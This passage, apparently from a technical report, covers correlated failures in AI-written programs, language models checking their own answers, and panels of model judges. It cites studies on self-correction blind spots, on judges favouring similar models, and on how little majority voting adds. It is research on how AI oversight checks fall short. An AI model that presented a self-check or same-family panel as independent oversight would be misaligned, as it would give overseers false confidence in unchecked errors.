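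The Python programs and the Pascal programs also had 419 such inputs each. These must be almost all the same inputs, since the total for all three languages was only 429. The versions with at least one failure form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the two versions came from different agent systems.

One mistake in geometry explains most of this. Two of the fifteen conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

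For two other conditions, the specification is ambiguous about whether to compare an angle itself or the remainder of the full turn, and the two comparisons can differ at limited precision. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This fits the angle errors but not the circle errors, where the text is clear enough and the geometry is hard.

### What voting gained

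The same experiment also provides the best evidence for N-version programming. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and counted a group as failing when at least two members failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The share with no failures rose from 56% for single versions to 68% (11,844) for groups. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single version failed 10,469 times.

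The last comparison may matter most in practice. Someone who commissions a single program can't know in advance whether it will be a bad one, and a vote among several programs reduces that risk. The human programs showed a similar benefit. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three from Knight and Leveson's versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

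Still, much of the improvement among the agents' programs came from outvoting one version. Without that version, the mean number of failures for single versions would have been 173 instead of 387. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two versions that never failed, so the vote could not have gone wrong. It could have gone wrong in the other 7,000 groups, but 1,548 of them had no failures. The remaining 5,452 failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. Voting removed most of the faults that were specific to one program but had almost no effect on the shared fault.

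### Two studies of model-written code

Two studies from July 2026 looked at tasks other than the anti-missile program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. Twelve models, mostly small or outdated, wrote solutions in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. The team discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Among the remaining programs, 66% of pairs failed together on ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and 72% did so on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

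Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, which was 43% and 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the shares were only 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt, even to request unconventional solutions, made little difference. The best mixed pair of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that its stronger member achieved alone.

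Programs that fail on different inputs can still share a fault. On one grid problem, 34 partly correct programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most had made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied only three problems but had thousands of programs for each. Fourteen language models wrote some of the programs, and the rest came from an archive of code that people wrote before such models were in common use. The team paired the programs and counted a failure only when both failed, which suits a system like an emergency shutdown, where either program can act alone. If each program fails with probability p and the failures are independent,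 a pair would be 1/p times as reliable as a single program.

| Problem, and how often one program fails | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one input in 10,000 | 168 times better | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, one input in 100,000 | 212 times better | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems, as Littlewood and Miller's theory allows if people and models find different inputs hard. On 3n+1, some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. This result is less solid because Almeida and colleagues reach such low failure rates by discarding the less reliable programs. They warn that a single remaining type of fault can then dominate the sample and inflate the gain.

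In the 3n+1 problem, a program receives two numbers and must find the length of the longest sequence that any starting value between them produces under a simple rule. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, about 43% of human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of those from commercial models. The tests combine first numbers from 1 to 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of those combinations. The failures therefore almost certainly come from assuming that the smaller number comes first. The models may have avoided this mistake partly because people have discussed the problem online for years.

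The results were reversed on a third problem, about factorials. Human programs did reasonably well, but the commercial models' programs failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 tests. Almeida and colleagues suspect that details such as the exact output format caused the failures. If so, a panel of these models' programs would have rejected correct output from a human's program.

Both studies find that model-written programs from one pool fail together more often than they would by chance, and that mixing sources helps. They differ on the value of changing the programming language. Nogueira and colleagues found that it raised the share of the possible gain only from 37% to 44%. Almeida and colleagues found much larger effects. On 3n+1, one pairing of C++ and Java programs improved reliability by a factor of 44,378, where independence would give 20,000. But Ron and colleagues' agents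 made the same circle mistake in all three languages. Changing the language presumably helps with faults that come from how a language handles numbers or memory, but not with an author's misunderstanding of the geometry.

### What a shared specification passes on

A new programmer may avoid another programmer's slips. One of Knight and Leveson's programmers forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures. Voting among versions handles that sort of fault well. But programmers working from the same specification have to solve the same hard cases and fill the same gaps. If the specification calls for a circle around three points, they all have to handle the case where the obvious circle is wrong. A different method can make such a case easier, but only measurement will show whether it has.

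Using different authors or methods doesn't help if the specification is wrong. If it states the wrong condition for a launch, every program that follows it correctly will launch at the wrong time, and all the versions will agree. The figures from these experiments don't include such errors, because the researchers scored each version against a reference that followed the same specification. Rovai's two calculations of objects in orbit agreed on wrong counts for much the same reason, since both used the same misreading of the status codes.

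Engineers can also write independent specifications. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues used two independent specifications in a formal language. Comparing them mathematically before anyone wrote the programs exposed faults in the specifications. In another experiment one person wrote all three specifications, so only the notation was independent. Even separate specifications start from a common idea of what the system is for, and somebody has to check that idea with the people who need the system. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner partly because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

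## Language models checking their own answers

When a language model reviews its own answer, the generator and the checker share the same training and gaps in knowledge, so they are likely to make the same errors. Developers use self-checking anyway because it needs no second model and because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, solving an equation may take a page of work, while testing a proposed solution only requires substituting it into the equation.

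Two 2024 papers summarised in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gave discouraging results on self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models could not fix their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make the answers worse. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no earlier study in which a prompted model's feedback had led to successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Both papers predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

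Correcting an error requires noticing it and finding the right answer, but a checker only has to notice it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these steps separately by giving three older models their own wrong solutions to school maths problems. GPT-3.5 called 81.5% of its wrong solutions incorrect, but fixed only 26.8% when told to verify and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10.1% incorrect but fixed 29.1%, presumably because it solved some problems again without recognising the mistake. A model that fixes some of its answers on review may therefore be a poor checker. A high detection rate in this test is also weak evidence of good checking, because the test used only wrong solutions and a model that rejected everything would have caught them all.

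### How much a self-check adds

The value of a check depends on the checker's misses, its false rejections and how often the generator was right to begin with. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, combine the three in one number:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, then checks its answers and accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the original 60%. If its miss rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, were 60% instead of 30%, it would accept 24 wrong answers and the gain would fall to 9 points. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gain of zero, and its Λ in the Odds Law is 1.

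The gain also equals the expected improvement from generating answers until the checker accepts one, with no limit on attempts. To test this, Lu and colleagues had 12 models solve problems and check answers in all 144 pairings of solver and checker. The predicted and actual improvements agreed more closely as the limit on attempts rose from three to ten.

They then studied 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and competition maths to factual recall. For the main comparison, 21 of the models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Llama 3 models of different sizes) and answers from other families. The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger within a family and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers.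 They had higher miss rates on their own answers and those from other models in their family, but slightly lower miss rates on answers from other families.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit of switching families. If a strong model is right 95% of the time, checking its own answers can raise its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. When it checks other families, it checks many weaker models, which make more errors and often more obvious ones. Some of the difference in gain therefore comes from checking weaker models rather than from checking a different family.

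Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking adds so little for reasoning models partly because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such a phrase doesn't prove that the model carried out a check, or that it checked well. But the explanation fits Han's result that later passes catch less, since a separate self-check would be another pass by the same checker.

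Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after training that taught them to reason. The trained versions solved far more problems and were better at checking answers from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking. The checker also accepted more wrong answers when the two families' solutions were more similar, based on a numerical measure of the texts' content.

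The gains from checking also varied by task, and were largest for Sudoku, logic problems and mathematics and smallest for factual questions. A checker can spot a repeated digit in a filled-in Sudoku grid, but one that doesn't know a country's capital can't check a claim about it by thinking harder. Matrix multiplication was among the tasks with lower gains, and Lu and colleagues write that a matrix product offers no comparable shortcut for checking. Freivalds' test is a more modest shortcut, but a model told only to judge an answer has no particular reason to use it.

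### Accepting one's own errors

A model might miss its own errors more often because it is especially bad at spotting them, or because it happens to make errors that any checker would find hard to catch. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities in an audit called VeriMap. The audit tested six small open models that take both images and text, using five sets of questions about medical images. Many of the questions depend on a small visual detail, such as which side of the body a finding is on.

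Each model answered the questions, then judged in a fresh session whether each answer was correct, seeing only the image, the question and the answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was between 52% and 60% on the five collections, where guessing would score 50%. These figures imply that the models accepted a little over 80% of their right answers, so Λ was only about 1.15. If half the original answers had been right, about 53.5% of the accepted answers would have been right.

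Five models that Jin and colleagues also tested on ordinary images had miss rates 22 to 34 points lower on those images, so the 71.0% figure is not typical of self-checking in general. Larger models would probably do better too.

The stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which each of the six models judged wrong answers from all six, giving 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. The checkers were not told which model had written each answer. Some checkers accepted more wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them, and some models' wrong answers were accepted more often by all checkers. Jin and colleagues adjusted for both effects and found that the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A checker that accepted 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept 78% of its own at the lower end of that range and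 93% at the upper end.

Judges built from language models are known to favour their own writing, so this result could reflect a preference for style. Such a preference should raise a judge's grades for its right answers as much as for its wrong ones, and wouldn't show that the judge has trouble seeing the particular errors it makes. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a further test with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the models accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the difference was 17.6 points.

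The extra 7.1 points are weak evidence that a general preference for one's own output is not the whole explanation. More than half of them came from one model, Gemma 4, which favoured its own wrong answers by 36 points and its own right answers by 10. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern. After a correction for multiple tests, no single model's preference, measured in odds, was significantly stronger for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

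The 10.5 points for right answers may not be about style either. A judge that solves the question again and compares answers, as in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, would favour its own answers, right or wrong, because it tends to reach them again. This probably explains much of what happened in VeriMap, since the models usually repeated the original error when they had to solve the question again without seeing their first answer.

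Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model had judged them correct. Only 1.5% to 5.9% became right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the revisions introduced more errors than they fixed.

### Noticing an error but not acting on it

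Models may be able to detect these errors but fail to act on them. A model may treat something it has just written as true, even though it would flag the same statement if someone else had written it. If so, presenting the answer to the model in a different way could make self-checking work well and reduce the need for a different kind of checker.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, provides the best evidence for this view. A conversation with a chat model consists of labelled turns, some belonging to the user and some to the model. Tsui took questions with wrong answers and presented each pair in two ways. In one, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replied. In the other, the user only asked the question, and the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own turn, which the model then continued. The wording of the error was identical.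 Tsui counted how often the model went on to reach the right answer and calculated

gap = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's turn).

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% of errors in school maths when they came from the user and 65.5% when they appeared in its own turn, a relative drop of 33%. Tsui calls this gap the "self-correction blind spot", and it averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. This report uses "blind spot" for errors that repeated checks keep missing, which Tsui's comparison of two ways of presenting an error doesn't measure.

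Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the gap by 89.3%. The table gives the average share of errors the 14 models corrected.

| Errors | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, then "Wait" | In the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Planted in school maths | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Taken from model-written maths solutions | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

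The models were clearly able to correct many of the errors they had left alone. Tsui attributes this to their training data. Datasets of model conversations used for ordinary training contain few examples in which a writer makes a mistake, says "wait" or "however" and corrects it, while datasets made from reasoning models contain many. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples, its gap shrank by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no gap.

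Tsui also found a pattern in two models' internal activity that depended on whose turn contained the error. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the pattern for the user's turn raised its correction rate on school maths from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. This supports the idea that the label itself suppresses correction, at least in that model.

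In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues reported a similar effect in agents that reason before acting. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's reasoning and told the agent to audit what it had written so far. In other runs they added an exact copy of the claim, labeled as a user message, tool output or a note from memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In 10 of them, the best label significantly increased the share of false claims that the agent explicitly called wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the agent already flagged at least two thirds of the false claims.

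Chen, Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to test whether the increase came merely from the attention drawn by showing the claim a second time. Repeating the claim inside the agent's reasoning barely helped. Setting the copy apart with a plain marker such as brackets raised the flagging rate from 16.7% to between 33% and 40%, and presenting the copy as a memory raised it to 70%. Both the separation and the label therefore seem to matter.

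However, the agents' final answers hardly improved. Many had already recalculated the correct value without mentioning the false one, and the study counted an error as caught only if the agent named it. An explicit warning is useful to a person reading the agent's reasoning, but a change in warnings is weak evidence of how many wrong answers would get through. The label did seem to affect answers in a separate test, where Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but adopted the same claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. One instruction to treat the memory as true raised the latter rate from 3.3% to 70%.

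### Errors that the model really made

Planting an error lets an experimenter change the label while keeping everything else fixed. The drawback is that the experimenter chooses the error. They can insert 5 × 16 = 96 into a problem the model would otherwise solve easily, whereas the model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge or reasoning falls short. These experiments therefore show that models sometimes ignore errors they could correct, but not how many of their real errors are of that kind.

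Tsui also tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own errors, taken from two collections of graded answers. The models had not corrected any of these errors when they first wrote the answers. When Tsui presented the same errors as the user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The contrast is clearest for the two models that were also used in the main tests.

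| Errors shown in the user's turn | Corrected by Llama-3.1-8B | Corrected by Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in trivial questions | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Planted in school maths | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Another model's real errors in maths | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| The model's own errors in maths | 9.9% | 6.4% |

Some of the difference reflects harder problems, because the set of the models' own maths errors includes olympiad questions. But leaving out the two olympiad-level sources raised both models' correction rates to only about 12%. Llama's rate was already low on another model's real errors, which suggests that planted errors are easier to correct in general. Qwen's rate fell most on its own errors.

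Tsui reasonably describes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models knew enough to catch. The models might have corrected more if "Wait" had prompted them to look again. The test also requires the right final answer, while a checker only needs to notice that something is wrong. A model could reject a flawed proof and still be unable to repair it.

VeriMap tested that easier task directly, and its models still rejected only 29% of their own wrong answers. They judged each answer in a fresh session, where it was part of the input and had no named author. This setup resembled Tsui's user turn, where models without reasoning training did much better on planted errors. Yet VeriMap's models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Presenting the answer as input evidently didn't remove the effect, although VeriMap's medical images are very different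 from Tsui's school maths.

The results for reasoning models support the same conclusion. Tsui found almost no gap between the two turns for Qwen3 in its reasoning mode and DeepSeek-R1, so they don't seem to need a change of label before they act on an error. Lu and colleagues found that models from the same two families gained very little from checking their own answers. If failing to act were the main obstacle to self-checking, models that had overcome it should have benefited most.

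A failure to act is still worth fixing where it occurs, since the fix takes almost no effort. *Cross-Context Review* proposes reviewing the answer in a new session, so that the model receives it as outside input. This may catch errors that an older model would otherwise have passed over, but the model in the new session still has the same knowledge and reads images the same way.

### Why better generators make errors that are harder to catch

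Self-checking may not improve as models do, because a better generator also leaves different errors behind. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge each other's solutions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. As the generators got stronger, nearly every checker caught a smaller share of their errors. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

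Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once. Otherwise, the result might be explained by strong models failing only on hard problems, where checking is hard too. They also found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong solutions that checkers caught. Difficulty mainly affected how checkers judged correct solutions, which they rejected more often on hard problems.

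Weaker and stronger models made different kinds of mistakes. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other errors visible in the text, which a checker can spot without knowing the answer. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to count these errors across many solutions and found that they became less frequent as the generator improved. A typical wrong solution from a strong model missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently from there, so every later step looked sound.

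The checkers' method made this worse. They tended to write their own solution and compare it with the one they were checking, much as *Competence, Not Accuracy* assumes. On the hardest problems, 39.1% of the false rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. This comparison also doesn't expose a wrong solution if the checker misses the same case as the generator.

Li's small study fits this pattern but adds little evidence for it. The strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-Chat, solved 94% of the problems but corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), while the two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs. With so few errors, DeepSeek's true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, and reports that 77% of DeepSeek's mistakes involved logic or a misreading of the problem, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's.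 However, these figures may be unreliable because the models classified their own mistakes, and the study was testing whether they can recognise them.

A checker can therefore help a weak generator more than a strong one. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the solutions of two Gemma 2 models. The filter reduced the smaller model's deficit to the larger one from 10.3 points to 2.5. With the strongest generators, GPT-4o added little and had only a small advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker checker. These models are all old now. Current checkers would catch many of the errors that GPT-4o missed, but current generators also no longer make many of those errors.

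Current models also tend to repeat their errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model tried every question six times. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and the chance that at least one of four tries was right was 97.9%. Even a perfect checker choosing among four answers would have corrected almost none of its errors, because the model was nearly always wrong on the same questions. For the other 17 models, the chance of failing all four tries was between 52% and 71% of the chance of failing a single try.

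A language model classified 73% of the remaining errors as failures of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. The most common errors were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

Extra reasoning did little to improve answers to visual questions. Kelly and colleagues' questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to get all four right on each of four tries. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased this score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The study didn't measure how well models judge answers, but longer reasoning gives a model room to check its work, and one would expect this difference if checking depends on evidence the model can go back to. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake still has the numbers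 and can work through them again. If it has misread which of two overlapping keys lies on top, further reasoning may only build on the misreading.

In the larger pool from which Kelly and colleagues selected their questions, human volunteers were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones, while models showed the reverse order. Someone who glances at the picture of the mugs may therefore catch an error that the model would repeat even after much longer reasoning.

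## Panels of several models as judges

A model that overlooks its own errors may still catch another model's, so developers often have several models judge an output and go by the majority. The mathematical argument for this goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability p. If p is above 1/2, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With p = 0.4 and nine voters, it is right only 27% of the time.

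The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem rests on premises about voters' competence and independence. Independence means that, for a given right answer, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time but always made the same mistakes, their majority would also be right 70% of the time.

### The effective number of votes

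Most panels fall somewhere between full independence and none, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of where. Record a 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right. Suppose all k judges have the same error rate, so that their scores have the same variance, v, and let φ be the mean correlation between two judges' scores. The average of the k scores on an item is the share of the panel that got it wrong. Each judge contributes v to the variance of the total, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes φv, so the variance of the average is

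[k × v + k(k − 1) × φv] / k² = v × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

With n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of nine judges has nine effective votes if φ is 0 and one if φ is 1. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, so adding judges eventually helps little, much like repeating passes by one checker. With φ = 0.2, a panel of any size is worth no more than five independent judges.

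The formula uses only correlations between pairs of judges, which don't determine how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all items, and any two of them are wrong together on a quarter, as chance would predict. Then φ is 0 and the formula gives three full votes. But the majority could be right on only 25% of items, if exactly two judges are wrong on three quarters of the items and none on the rest. It could also be right on 75%, if exactly one judge is wrong on three quarters of the items and all three are wrong on the rest.

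Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model in a group fails on the same question. This rate limits how accurate a vote can be, because a vote can't select an answer that no model gave. When Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition maths problems, all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the effective number of votes can understate how many errors a large panel misses unanimously.

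### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, each labelled by a hundred people, and counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

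The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel of nine had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Groups of five judges averaged 1.96 effective votes.

To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated nine independent judges, each confusing one label with another at the same rates as its real counterpart. These rates were measured separately for items on which people disagreed a little, somewhat and a lot. Kohli repeated the comparison on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a task of choosing the more plausible explanation of some events (AlphaNLI), and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

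| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of independent voting on the three language tasks and about 7 points short on RewardBench. It also did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible lead on MNLI. Comparing the panel with its best member is a little unfair, since finding the best judge requires a set of labeled items.

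When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would have been. They gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than expected by chance.

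Some of these "errors" are debatable, because people often disagreed about the label too. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which human annotators disagreed most. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it had the fewest on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on a human majority.

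Kohli also estimates that differences in difficulty explain only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. But Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, and an item can be easy for people and hard for every model. Differences in difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee used to explain why separately written programs fail together, may therefore explain much more of the correlation than 6.8% suggests.

For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. People are probably more independent than these models, but the method is biased in their favour because it counts the answer most annotators chose as correct. This means that a majority of the annotators can never share a mistake, as a majority of the models can.

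Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three collections of language items and found that a much larger panel, of 32 judges, still had only between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also asked how many random human labels would reproduce the full spread of human opinion as accurately as the panel did. By that measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people, so a panel's effective size depends somewhat on its purpose.

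### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two judges can be wrong about the same question but give different answers. This matters when a judge solves the question itself, because it then misses only the errors it has also made. It makes no difference for a panel that only accepts or rejects.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% from guessing.

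In the earlier example of a judge that solves a four-option question with probability 0.7, 60% agreement would raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer from 10% to 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. It would be higher if the judge also tended to fail on the same questions as the generator.

Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models agreed most on their errors. On the leaderboard with 71 models, their regression predicts 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company and architecture together add 14 points, and the same increase in accuracy adds 5. Accuracy and shared origin both evidently matter, so a panel of the best models from several companies may still make much the same mistakes.

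Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. On a panel, the two models together would have provided little more than one independent vote.

Part of the correlation among accurate models could come from errors in the answer key, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Such errors seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The link between accuracy and shared errors also fits an older argument about voters. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that there is a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence, the two premises of most jury theorems. For language models, one likely reason for the link is that companies improve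 their models with similar data and methods.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but a majority vote provides no way to tell which model to follow.

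### Judges favour similar models

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

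Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives their observed agreement on one question. The first term is the average of this agreement over all the questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions with accuracies of 80% and 70%, and always choose a single option. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 2%, so their expected agreement is 58%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.40. Independent models would score 0, and models that agree less often than expected by chance would score below 0.

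Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% compared with 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy.

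As with self-checking, this bias may arise because a similar model is more likely to give the answer the judge would have given, rather than because the judge prefers a familiar style. Either way, excluding a model from judging its own work doesn't remove the bias if the replacement judge makes the same mistakes.

Across the 130 models in the same paper, CAPA rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to account for the trend. All of these models are now old, but Chen's 2026 results on newer ones also show substantial error correlation across families.

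### When a panel or a different model helps

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) provides part of the case for panels. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R. The judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the paper measured their agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

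| Question set | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

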